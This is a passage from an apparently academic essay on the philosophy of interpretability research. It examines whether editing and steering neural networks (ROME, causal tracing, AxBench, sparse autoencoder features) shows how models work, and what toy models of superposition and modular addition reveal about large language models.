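The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known defence of manipulation as evidence, writing of electrons in 1983 that "if you can spray them then they are real". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, he worried that simple cases, such as changing the charge on an oil drop, were not enough because they involve only one property of the electron. He thought physicists become fully convinced when they can build new devices that use various well-understood properties of electrons to investigate something else. *Experimentation and scientific realism* (Hacking 1997) calls such entities tools for doing, not for thinking.

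But Hacking's conclusion is about entities. *Making the unreal real* explains that this kind of realist believes in the things experimenters can manipulate but stays sceptical about the theories that describe them. Critics doubt that manipulating something is enough reason to believe it exists. For example, engineers manipulate "holes" in semiconductors, which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges, but it is at least debatable whether a hole is a thing at all.

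Hacking's argument is of limited use for neural networks because it leaves open the theoretical question in dispute, which is what a model does with a given direction in its activity. Nobody doubts that the direction exists, since the researcher has its numerical values. The more demanding version of his argument does suggest a good test of whether researchers understand a feature. They should be able to use it to find out something else about the model.

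James Woodward and Carl Craver connect control with explanation more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Woodward in a tradition that treats causal relationships as ones people could potentially use for control. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich say that Craver's mutual manipulability test extends Woodward's account to experiments on wholes and their parts. On both views, a good explanation should help predict the effects of interventions, which is roughly why Kästner and Crook expect mechanistic research to improve control.

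Neither view supports the backwards inference from a successful intervention to the model's own mechanism. A successful steering experiment finds a cause in Woodward's sense, but that cause is the vector the researcher added. The model's own activity along that direction may not have the same effect without the added vector. Like patching, steering and editing cover only half of Craver's test.

We can also explain things we can't control, as astronomers can explain an eclipse but can't prevent one. A researcher might understand how a network produces a behaviour and still have no good way to change it, perhaps because many layers contribute or because other components compensate. Failing to control a behaviour is therefore weak evidence against an explanation of it. Success may or may not be stronger evidence for an explanation, depending on the case. The most closely studied case is the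 editing of facts.

### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". They then restored the clean state at one position and layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

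Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its name, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

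To test this, they developed a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that returns a value vector for a given key vector. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

1. Find the key k, which is the average activity inside the MLP at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts.
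2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, and that barely changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it returns v for k and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary. Suppose C is the identity matrix, k is (1, 0), the layer returns (2, 0) for k before the edit, and the desired value is (0, 3). The edit adds the difference, (−2, 3), to the output for k, so the layer then returns exactly (0, 3). The output for the key (0, 1) stays the same. The output for the key (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 0.6 × (−2, 3) = (−1.2, 1.8), so the edit also partly applies to subjects whose keys are similar to k.

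Meng and colleagues tested for this kind of leakage with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and prompts about similar subjects. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the appropriate answer a higher probability than the alternative.

| Method | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to rephrasings | Original answer for similar subjects |
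|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. ROME also worked best at the last token of the subject, and its edits carried over to rephrasings most reliably around layer 18. Meng and colleagues took these results as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the facts, and as evidence that they understood how the facts are stored as well as where.

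ROME's edits generalize less than its scores suggest. Meng and colleagues point out that the edits work in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's city does not change the model's answer about Seattle's famous landmark. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested whether ROME's edits extend to reversed statements and to synonyms. In both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, the scores were much lower than for the edited statement itself. The paper argues that ROME changes an association between particular tokens. If that is right, ROME's success better confirms a theory about how the model completes certain phrases than one about where it keeps its knowledge.

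### Does tracing predict where edits succeed?

Meng and colleagues averaged their tracing and editing results over many facts before comparing them. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if tracing a particular fact reveals nothing about where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the two sets of results fact by fact.

They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact statements that it completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts outside that range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues then used ROME to edit every fact at each of nine layers and scored each edit by

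rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

If tracing shows where to edit, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit scores they could predict from each piece of information.

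| Information used | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who already knows which layer she is editing gains 0.1 percentage points from the tracing result. She would do better to ignore it and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

These figures are a little less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variation presumably lies between the last layer and the others, which leaves tracing little to predict. But when Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average across all of them, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, scores for rephrasings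 and similar subjects, and a localisation method that sets activity to zero.

### Storing a fact and overriding it

One reply is that an edit can inject a new answer without altering the old one. Someone can change the address on a parcel at any depot along its route, but this doesn't show that the original address was written there. In a transformer, information about the subject builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so a strong enough addition at one layer might outweigh what five or ten others contribute.

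Hase and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. They hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. But they find this puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers can damage it badly, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues had relied on a study that found the opposite, that layers can be swapped with little effect, and neither paper resolves the conflict.

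If overriding is the whole explanation, tracing should become more useful for editing tasks that more closely resemble tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four such tasks, using facts such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. They trained the model to give the answer it had given under noise, to make "Spain" less likely, to make "Spain" more likely, and to answer "Spain" even when noise obscured the university's name. Only the last task, which copies the conditions of causal tracing, showed a clear positive relationship between tracing results and editing success. Even there, tracing results accounted for only about an additional 3 per cent of the variation in success.

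The result for making "Spain" less likely seems the most damaging to tracing, since erasing a fact ought to require finding it. A defender of tracing can reply that this was another case of overriding. The researchers erased facts by lowering the probability of the right answer, and an edit could do that by suppressing the word "Spain" later in the model, without removing the fact. Testing whether the fact is still recoverable after the edit, from differently worded questions or with a probe, would help settle the matter.

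Tracing also differs from editing in that it restores states rather than changing weights. Restoring a state shows that it carries information about the subject at that point, but doesn't identify the weights that supplied the information. Hase and colleagues accept this and do not claim that causal tracing is wrong about what it measures. They credit it with showing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average, though they note that a test on individual facts would be stronger evidence. Their experiments cover only short English statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

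These replies protect the localisation claim, but if tracing and editing answer different questions, Meng and colleagues can't cite a successful edit as evidence that tracing found the right place. Hase and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the many other studies that validate a localisation by manipulating the part it identifies.

### Steering against simple baselines

Researchers make a similar argument about sparse autoencoders. If turning up a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" makes a model write about the bridge, they have some reason to think the label is right. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of steering with the alternatives. It takes its concepts from labels that others had given to autoencoder features, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma models.

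For each concept, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions while steering it. They used five to choose the steering strength and the other five to evaluate the steering. Another language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

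Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in a passage, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
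| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won easily, and it controls the model without any mechanistic explanation, since writing a prompt requires no theory of the model's internal parts. The direction trained for both tasks came next among the methods in the table. But it was trained partly to make the model produce text containing the concept, so we would expect it to succeed regardless of how the model normally produces such text.

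How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of averages but steered less than half as well, which fits what Marks and Tegmark found for truth. When Wu and colleagues replaced each autoencoder feature with the one that best detected the concept, detection improved greatly and steering got slightly worse. Evidently, a correct account of when a feature is active can leave out what happens when someone increases its activation.

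The low scores for autoencoders are weak evidence against the features, because an automatic pipeline wrote the labels. Wu and colleagues say that it often picked out individual words and missed more abstract concepts. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually represents bats, steering with it may fail the test because the label is wrong. Mislabelling is less likely to affect a comparison reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language. A difference of averages scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 among autoencoder features. But the chosen settings used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the autoencoder alone.

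### Reading a feature's meaning from steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) ask whether better labels would help. They also explicitly infer meaning from control, holding that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label.

Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from the tags that users put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They labeled a feature of Gemma-2-9B "baseball" if it was active often enough in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, used a score from earlier research to keep features likely to affect the output, and took the 50 best matches. To steer the model, they chose a fixed value between 100 and 575 for each feature and held the feature at that value.

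On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a common lightweight fine-tuning method, had done in AxBench. They still fell short of prompting overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal of AxBench. The comparison is not like for like, because AxBench sampled concepts from a general list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Their labels were also simpler, which seems to have helped prompting too. They say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the best strength for each concept. The study shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but not how many.

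Jørgensen and Hansen's study is better evidence about meaning than the usual steering demonstration, because they chose the labels mainly from the inputs that activate each feature and then checked what the feature causes. The AxBench results show that labels chosen from inputs can easily fail to predict a feature's effects. When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the filter for features likely to affect the output, performance fell only modestly, so the filter can't account for most of the success. They tuned other settings using steering results, but kept one of the two layers and four of the forums out of the tuning.

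"Ground truth" is still too strong a term. A judge asked only whether a response includes baseball could give full marks to a feature for ball games in general, or for American sport. Matching features to tags excludes some of these alternatives, but the steering result doesn't. It would help if the judge chose between "baseball" and neighbouring labels without knowing which one the researchers had assigned.

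Steering also held the feature at a high value on every token, though a sparse feature is normally inactive on most tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as a kind of controlled damage. To test whether the feature has this function in ordinary use, a researcher could set it to zero while the unsteered model writes about baseball, and check whether the baseball content fades while other subjects remain.

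### How much a success should count

Suppose a researcher gives her proposed mechanism a probability of 0.3. She plans to steer with it and thinks the steering will succeed with probability 0.9 if she is right. But a strong push might well work for some other reason, so she puts the chance of success at 0.6 if she is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, a success should raise her probability to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

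Now suppose she makes a riskier prediction, which has a 0.7 chance of coming true if she is right and only a 0.05 chance if she is wrong. A success then gives

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.21 / 0.245 ≈ 0.86

She is less likely to succeed in the second test even if her mechanism is correct, but a success there is much stronger evidence for it. Success in the first test is 1.5 times as likely if the mechanism is correct as if it is wrong, while in the second it is 14 times as likely. She would need seven independent successes in the first test to outweigh one in the second, and they would seldom be independent, because a push that works for the wrong reason on one prompt will probably work on similar ones.

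ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 of GPT-J and above 96 per cent at nearly every other layer. We can treat these, very roughly, as a 0.99 chance of success if the layer stores the fact and a 0.97 chance if it doesn't, a ratio close to 1. A successful edit then raises the probability that the layer stores the fact from 0.3 to only 0.304, so even almost perfect control provides almost no evidence of where the fact is stored.

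A prediction is risky when it includes details that a wrong explanation would be unlikely to get right. The Othello-GPT interventions did well by this standard, because a changed board determines a whole set of legal moves. A researcher editing the Space Needle's location might predict that an edit at the traced layer will make the model place it in Paris, that the same edit will fail at a layer where tracing found nothing, and that the edited model will then say tickets are bought in euros. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that the second prediction would usually be false.

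### Controls

A researcher can often estimate how likely success would be under a wrong explanation by running the intervention in conditions where the proposed mechanism plays no part, so the 0.6 and the 0.05 needn't be guesses.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same edit at parts that should not matter | Any part would have done |
| Random or unrelated directions of the same size | Any push this strong would have done |
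| Running the method without changing the feature | The method itself disturbs the model |
| Values that the feature takes on ordinary inputs | Only unnaturally strong activity has the effect |
| Ratings for neighbouring concepts and other tasks | The intervention acts on something broader |
| Consequences that the researcher did not train for | The edit changed a phrase and little else |
| Removing the feature when the behaviour occurs by itself | The model normally uses another route |

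Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several of these for autoencoders. Running the method without changing the feature is especially important there, because an autoencoder reproduces a model's activity only approximately. Suppose the activity along some direction is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 8, and the researcher's change to the feature should add 3. If she substitutes the edited reconstruction, the result is 11, so the activity has risen by only 1. She can avoid this by adding just the change to the original activity h:

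edited activity = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit, and D converts features back into activity. In the example, this gives the intended 13. Jørgensen and Hansen edited their features this way.

The table omits comparisons with prompting or fine-tuning because they test whether a steering method is worth using. Performing better or worse than prompting does not establish whether the method acts on the right mechanism.

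An intervention can pass several of these controls and still work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as happened with dormant directions in subspace patching. The most direct test for this is to remove the feature, along with any likely backups, while the model is producing the behaviour naturally.

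## Judging what a toy model shows about a large model

Controls like these are much easier to run on a small network than on a large one. Interpretability researchers therefore often study toy models, small networks trained on simple tasks, and suggest that larger models may work similarly. Millière and Buckner caution that even toy transformers may differ from large language models in architecture, training objective, data and size. How much those differences matter depends on what the researcher wants to infer. Philosophers of science have drawn some useful distinctions from toy models in other fields.

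### Idealisation

Every toy model distorts the thing it is about. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, sorted these distortions by scientists' reasons for making them. A Galilean idealiser simplifies a problem to solve it, and expects to put the missing details back later. A minimalist keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon, and thinks that adding the rest would not improve the explanation. Other scientists, such as weather forecasters, build several incompatible models because no single model serves all their purposes.

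Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, stress that each practice of idealisation needs its own justification. If a researcher calls her toy network a first step, she should eventually produce a more realistic one. If she says it captures the essential cause, she is wrong if something she left out turns out to matter. She may not have to remove every distortion, though. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue from examples in physics that scientists can check an idealisation without fully reversing it.

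In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) ask whether a toy model is embedded in a theory. A model of the Sun and one planet, for example, is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, a very well-confirmed theory. The model leaves out the other planets, but a physicist can use the theory to add them and calculate the error in the simple orbit. The model therefore gives her a how-actually explanation, meaning one that is at least approximately true of the real planet.

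Reutlinger and colleagues call Thomas Schelling's model of segregation autonomous because it has no such theory behind it. Agents of two colours start at random places on a grid, and each one moves if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. Segregated neighbourhoods soon form, although the agents would also stay in mixed ones. The model leaves out incomes and much else, and nobody has a confirmed theory for working out what adding them would do. It therefore gives a how-possibly explanation, which shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that it arose this way in Chicago. Reutlinger and colleagues think this is still worth knowing because it refutes the claim that segregation must result from racism and can suggest more realistic models. They allow that some autonomous toy models may explain more.

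Toy networks are currently mostly autonomous, meaning that they are not embedded in a well-confirmed theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is emerging, partly from idealised cases that researchers can solve exactly. But they expect this theory mainly to predict coarse statistics of training, and to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases. Toy models are usually small or handcrafted, so even a mature theory might not cover them.

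### Constructs and specimens

Biologists also call fruit flies models, but Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that flies support inferences differently from theoretical models. Vito Volterra chose what went into his equations for predators and prey, then argued that real fisheries were similar enough for his results to apply. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan collected flies and studied how heredity worked in them. He treated a fly as a specimen of a wider class of organisms, so he needed evidence that it was representative.

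Such evidence may be circumstantial. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve impulses arise in the squid's giant axon, sodium and potassium were already known to have similar effects in frogs, cuttlefish and other organisms, which suggested that the mechanism was widespread. Biologists can also appeal to common ancestry, since related species often inherit the same basic mechanisms. *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* disputes Levy and Currie's contrast between specimens and representations, but on either view biologists have to justify extending findings from flies to other animals.

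A toy network resembles both Volterra's equations and Morgan's flies. The researcher designs the task and the architecture, as Volterra designed his equations, but training sets the weights, so she has to examine the result much as Morgan examined his flies. She usually can't appeal to ancestry, because a toy and a large model don't inherit their circuits from a common ancestor. She has only circumstantial evidence, such as that both are transformers trained by gradient descent. She can't rely on an established specimen either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers haven't agreed on what the field's fruit fly should be.

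No philosopher seems to have applied these distinctions to the field's two best-known toy models, which concern superposition and modular addition. Millière and Buckner describe both, and Williams and colleagues cite the work on superposition. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez draws on the philosophy of toy models, but he applies it to simple models that stand in for opaque ones.

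### Storing more features than there are dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic explored one possible reason why the same neuron may respond to both cats and cars, which is that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions. They call this superposition. Their toy takes a list of features x, compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, and tries to reconstruct the original:

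h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature is 0 with some fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network must store two features in a single number. It can add the first feature to that number and subtract the second, with b set to 0.

| Features | Stored number | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
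| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

This works perfectly unless both features are active at once. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p²/3. The network could instead store only the first feature and always output the average value of the second, which gives an average error of p/3 − p²/4. When p is 0.9, storing both is worse, with an error of 0.27 against about 0.10. When p is 0.05, storing both gives an error about 19 times smaller than storing one. Sharing a dimension therefore reduces the error if the features are rarely active. Sharing wouldn't work without ReLU, because the first row of the table would then be 1, −1.

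Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained. A network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important when all the features were always active. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Larger versions produced other regular shapes, and features often went abruptly from being ignored to being stored.

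The toy model leaves out a lot. Elhage and colleagues chose its features in advance, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's features. The toy's main task was to reproduce its input, although they also trained a network to compute absolute values. They said it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

This is a how-possibly explanation, much like Schelling's, of why neurons in language models respond to unrelated things. Victor Lecomte and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 2023, showing that neurons can come to respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, partly because of chance differences in the starting weights. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is therefore poor evidence of superposition, because either explanation could account for it.

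The better evidence comes from language models themselves. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than a hundred features in Pythia models. In the early layers, many features seemed to be spread over combinations of neurons that other features also used, as expected under superposition, but some features in the middle layers seemed to have their own neurons. In 2025, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used a version of Elhage's toy model to predict that if a model stores nearly all its features in superposition, its prediction error should fall roughly in inverse proportion to its width. They found that the error in several families of open language models followed this pattern. This prediction could more easily have turned out false than the prediction that some neurons will respond to two things, though other theories of how error falls with size might fit the same curves.

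The pentagons are probably the result least likely to carry over, because such shapes depend on how important the features are and how they occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features tend to occur together, the arrangement changed, but features still shared dimensions. This test relaxes one assumption of the toy model and is a good example of the kind of partial check Luo and Chua defend.

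### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock face numbered 0 to 11, each step is 30°. Adding 7 and 8 means turning 210° and then another 240°. The total is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12.

A network can do this by storing each number as the cosine and sine of its angle and using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

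For 7 and 8, the cosines are about −0.866 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.866. The formula gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, which is the cosine of 90°. A similar formula gives the sine, which is 1. The network can then score each possible answer c by cos(90° − 30° × c). The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 score almost as high, at 0.87. A second dial, on which each step is 150°, helps because 3 still scores 1 there but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both dials are added, 3 gets 2 and no other number gets more than 1.

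Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer in 2023. They had trained it to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and learned to add the others only much later, a pattern known as grokking. The trained network stored the numbers as cosines and sines, mainly at five frequencies, which correspond to five dials with different steps. Most of its neurons closely followed the products in the formula above. Ablating any of the five frequencies made the network's predictions worse, but ablating all the others did not.

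This is about the strongest evidence for a causal role in this field, since the weights, the activity and the ablations all indicate the same operation. It comes close to a how-actually explanation of that one network. It is less clear what the evidence shows about any other network, even one trained on the same task.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm. These networks average the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies at 225°, and the midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies directly opposite at 45°. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network only has to tell the lines apart. The method fails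 for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. For those pairs, the network has to rely on a dial with different steps.

Both algorithms place the numbers on circles, so finding circles doesn't show which one a network uses. But a network using the clock algorithm should be equally confident about every pair with the same total, whereas one using the pizza algorithm should be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to sort their networks. Those with ordinary attention mostly used the clock, and those that had to attend equally to both numbers used the pizza. When the researchers gradually varied attention strength and network width, the algorithm could switch quite suddenly.

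Most people who wanted to generalise from a toy model wouldn't worry about a change this small, yet it changed which algorithm the network learned. Someone who examined only one of these networks couldn't have told whether its algorithm was typical. In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If they are right, the abstract algorithm is more likely to generalise than either version. But a claim about which operations the neurons perform would still be true of only some of the networks.

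### Arithmetic in language models

Language models do face problems like 7 + 8 modulo 12, for example when someone asks which month comes eight months after July. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the months, and the days of the week, roughly as circles. When the researchers moved the models' activity to another point on a circle, the answers tended to change to match. Like changing the board in Othello-GPT, this gives good evidence that the models use the circles. But GPT-2 also arranges the days in a circle and still gets most such problems wrong, so a model can have the circle without a working method of addition.

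Ordinary addition is a harder test of transfer, because sums like 36 + 59 don't wrap around. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number by its size and its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. For instance, 27 and 37 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10. Together, size and position form a kind of helix. Replacing the models' activity with the fitted helix preserved their answers better than several alternatives. In GPT-J, the model they analyzed most fully, they concluded that attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers together and MLP layers turn them into the helix for the sum. They call this the clock algorithm, but they couldn't identify the exact trigonometric steps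 the MLP layers take, which are the steps that distinguished the clock from the pizza algorithm in the toy model.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) after studying several models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They found a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between about 150 and 180, and raises the logits of answers in that range. Others respond to remainders or to the range that one of the input numbers falls in. Many of these rules together support the right answer, though none gives it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and deny that the models have one general algorithm.

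Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active for answers ending in 2 follows a heuristic, but it could also be reading one position on the circle that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues showed that ablating the neurons for a heuristic mostly hurt the problems to which it applied. That fits their account, but a rotation built from many neurons, each covering part of a circle, could also fail on only some problems. A better test would be to shift one number's representation by a fixed amount at points along the whole helix, using numbers that the researcher didn't use to fit it. The model's answers should shift by that amount everywhere if it has a general method, but only in some ranges if it has a collection of separate rules.

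*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. Finding the last digit is modular addition, as in the toy model, with a modulus of 10 instead of 113, but the features doing it looked more like entries in an addition table than a rotation. In other models, Tanja Baeumel and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Periodic representations therefore seem to have carried over fairly well from the toy model to language models, but the evidence that the toy model's algorithm also carried over is much weaker.

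A study by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) suggests one reason for caution about the toy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition and found that it used low-frequency waves to estimate the size of an answer and high-frequency ones for properties such as whether it was odd. When they trained the same kind of model on addition from scratch, it didn't learn to use the high-frequency waves and was less accurate. Giving an untrained model a pretrained model's number representations largely solved the problem. Pretraining therefore affected how the model learned to add, and the modular addition toy has no pretraining. Anyone who defends the toy as a minimalist idealisation has to explain why this omission doesn't matter.

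The toy model may have been most useful as a guide to what to look for. Levy and Currie describe the same practice in genetics, where biologists find a DNA sequence in one organism and then check whether it occurs in another. They point out that the first organism serves as a guide, while the evidence about the second comes from examining the second. Likewise, the evidence for helices in GPT-J comes from experiments on GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark's conclusion would be just as strong if nobody had trained a network on modular addition, though they might not have thought to look for helices.

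A researcher who wants to use a toy model as more than a guide seems to need to know how the large model works before she can tell whether the toy resembles it, and then she wouldn't need the toy. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* applies the philosopher Daniel Steel's work on this problem to research on language models. Steel proposes comparing the two only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. For addition, the researcher might take the circles as established and compare only the step that combines them, since the toy networks differed from each other there.

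### Casper's complaint

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in 2023 that toy problems avoid the hard part of interpretability. A researcher has to form a hypothesis about how a network works and then test it, and Casper thinks testing is the easier job. He compares forming a hypothesis to writing a program that matches some behaviour, which computer scientists have found scales badly when they try to automate it. Toy tasks are simple enough that a person can form the hypothesis by hand, but a task for which a person can easily write a program didn't need deep learning. He sees no more reason to expect solving toy problems by hand to lead to progress on large models than to expect writing small programs by hand to solve automatic programming.

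Modular addition fits the complaint only partly. Anyone can write a program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder, but the network learned a different method that used cosines. Few people would have guessed this, so the researchers had to discover it by studying the network. The task's neat mathematical structure helped them a great deal, because most of the evidence became visible once they looked for waves. Nobody knows of any such structure for writing a polite refusal or summarising a contract.

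In an online discussion of Casper's argument, one critic replied that scientists have often developed useful theories by solving toy problems. Casper agreed, but said that such work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that six years of research on circuits had shown no clear trend in that direction. Work on superposition is the best counterexample, because it helped to motivate sparse autoencoders, which generate candidate features automatically in large models. But it is only a partial counterexample, because an autoencoder produces a list of features rather than a program, and autoencoder features were much worse than prompting at steering models in the AxBench comparison.

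Another defence of toy models doesn't depend on their resembling large models. *Talk about toy models* uses an example from physics to argue that a toy model can serve an important purpose without representing anything. In interpretability, one such purpose can be to test a method on a network where the researcher already knows the answer. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A researcher can test a method for finding circuits on such a transformer by checking whether it recovers the program. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, defends brain models with two or three neurons partly for the same reason. Casper himself set two puzzles of this sort in 2023, using small networks he had trained on hidden rules, and Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months.

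I think this defence succeeds, but it supports failures better than successes.

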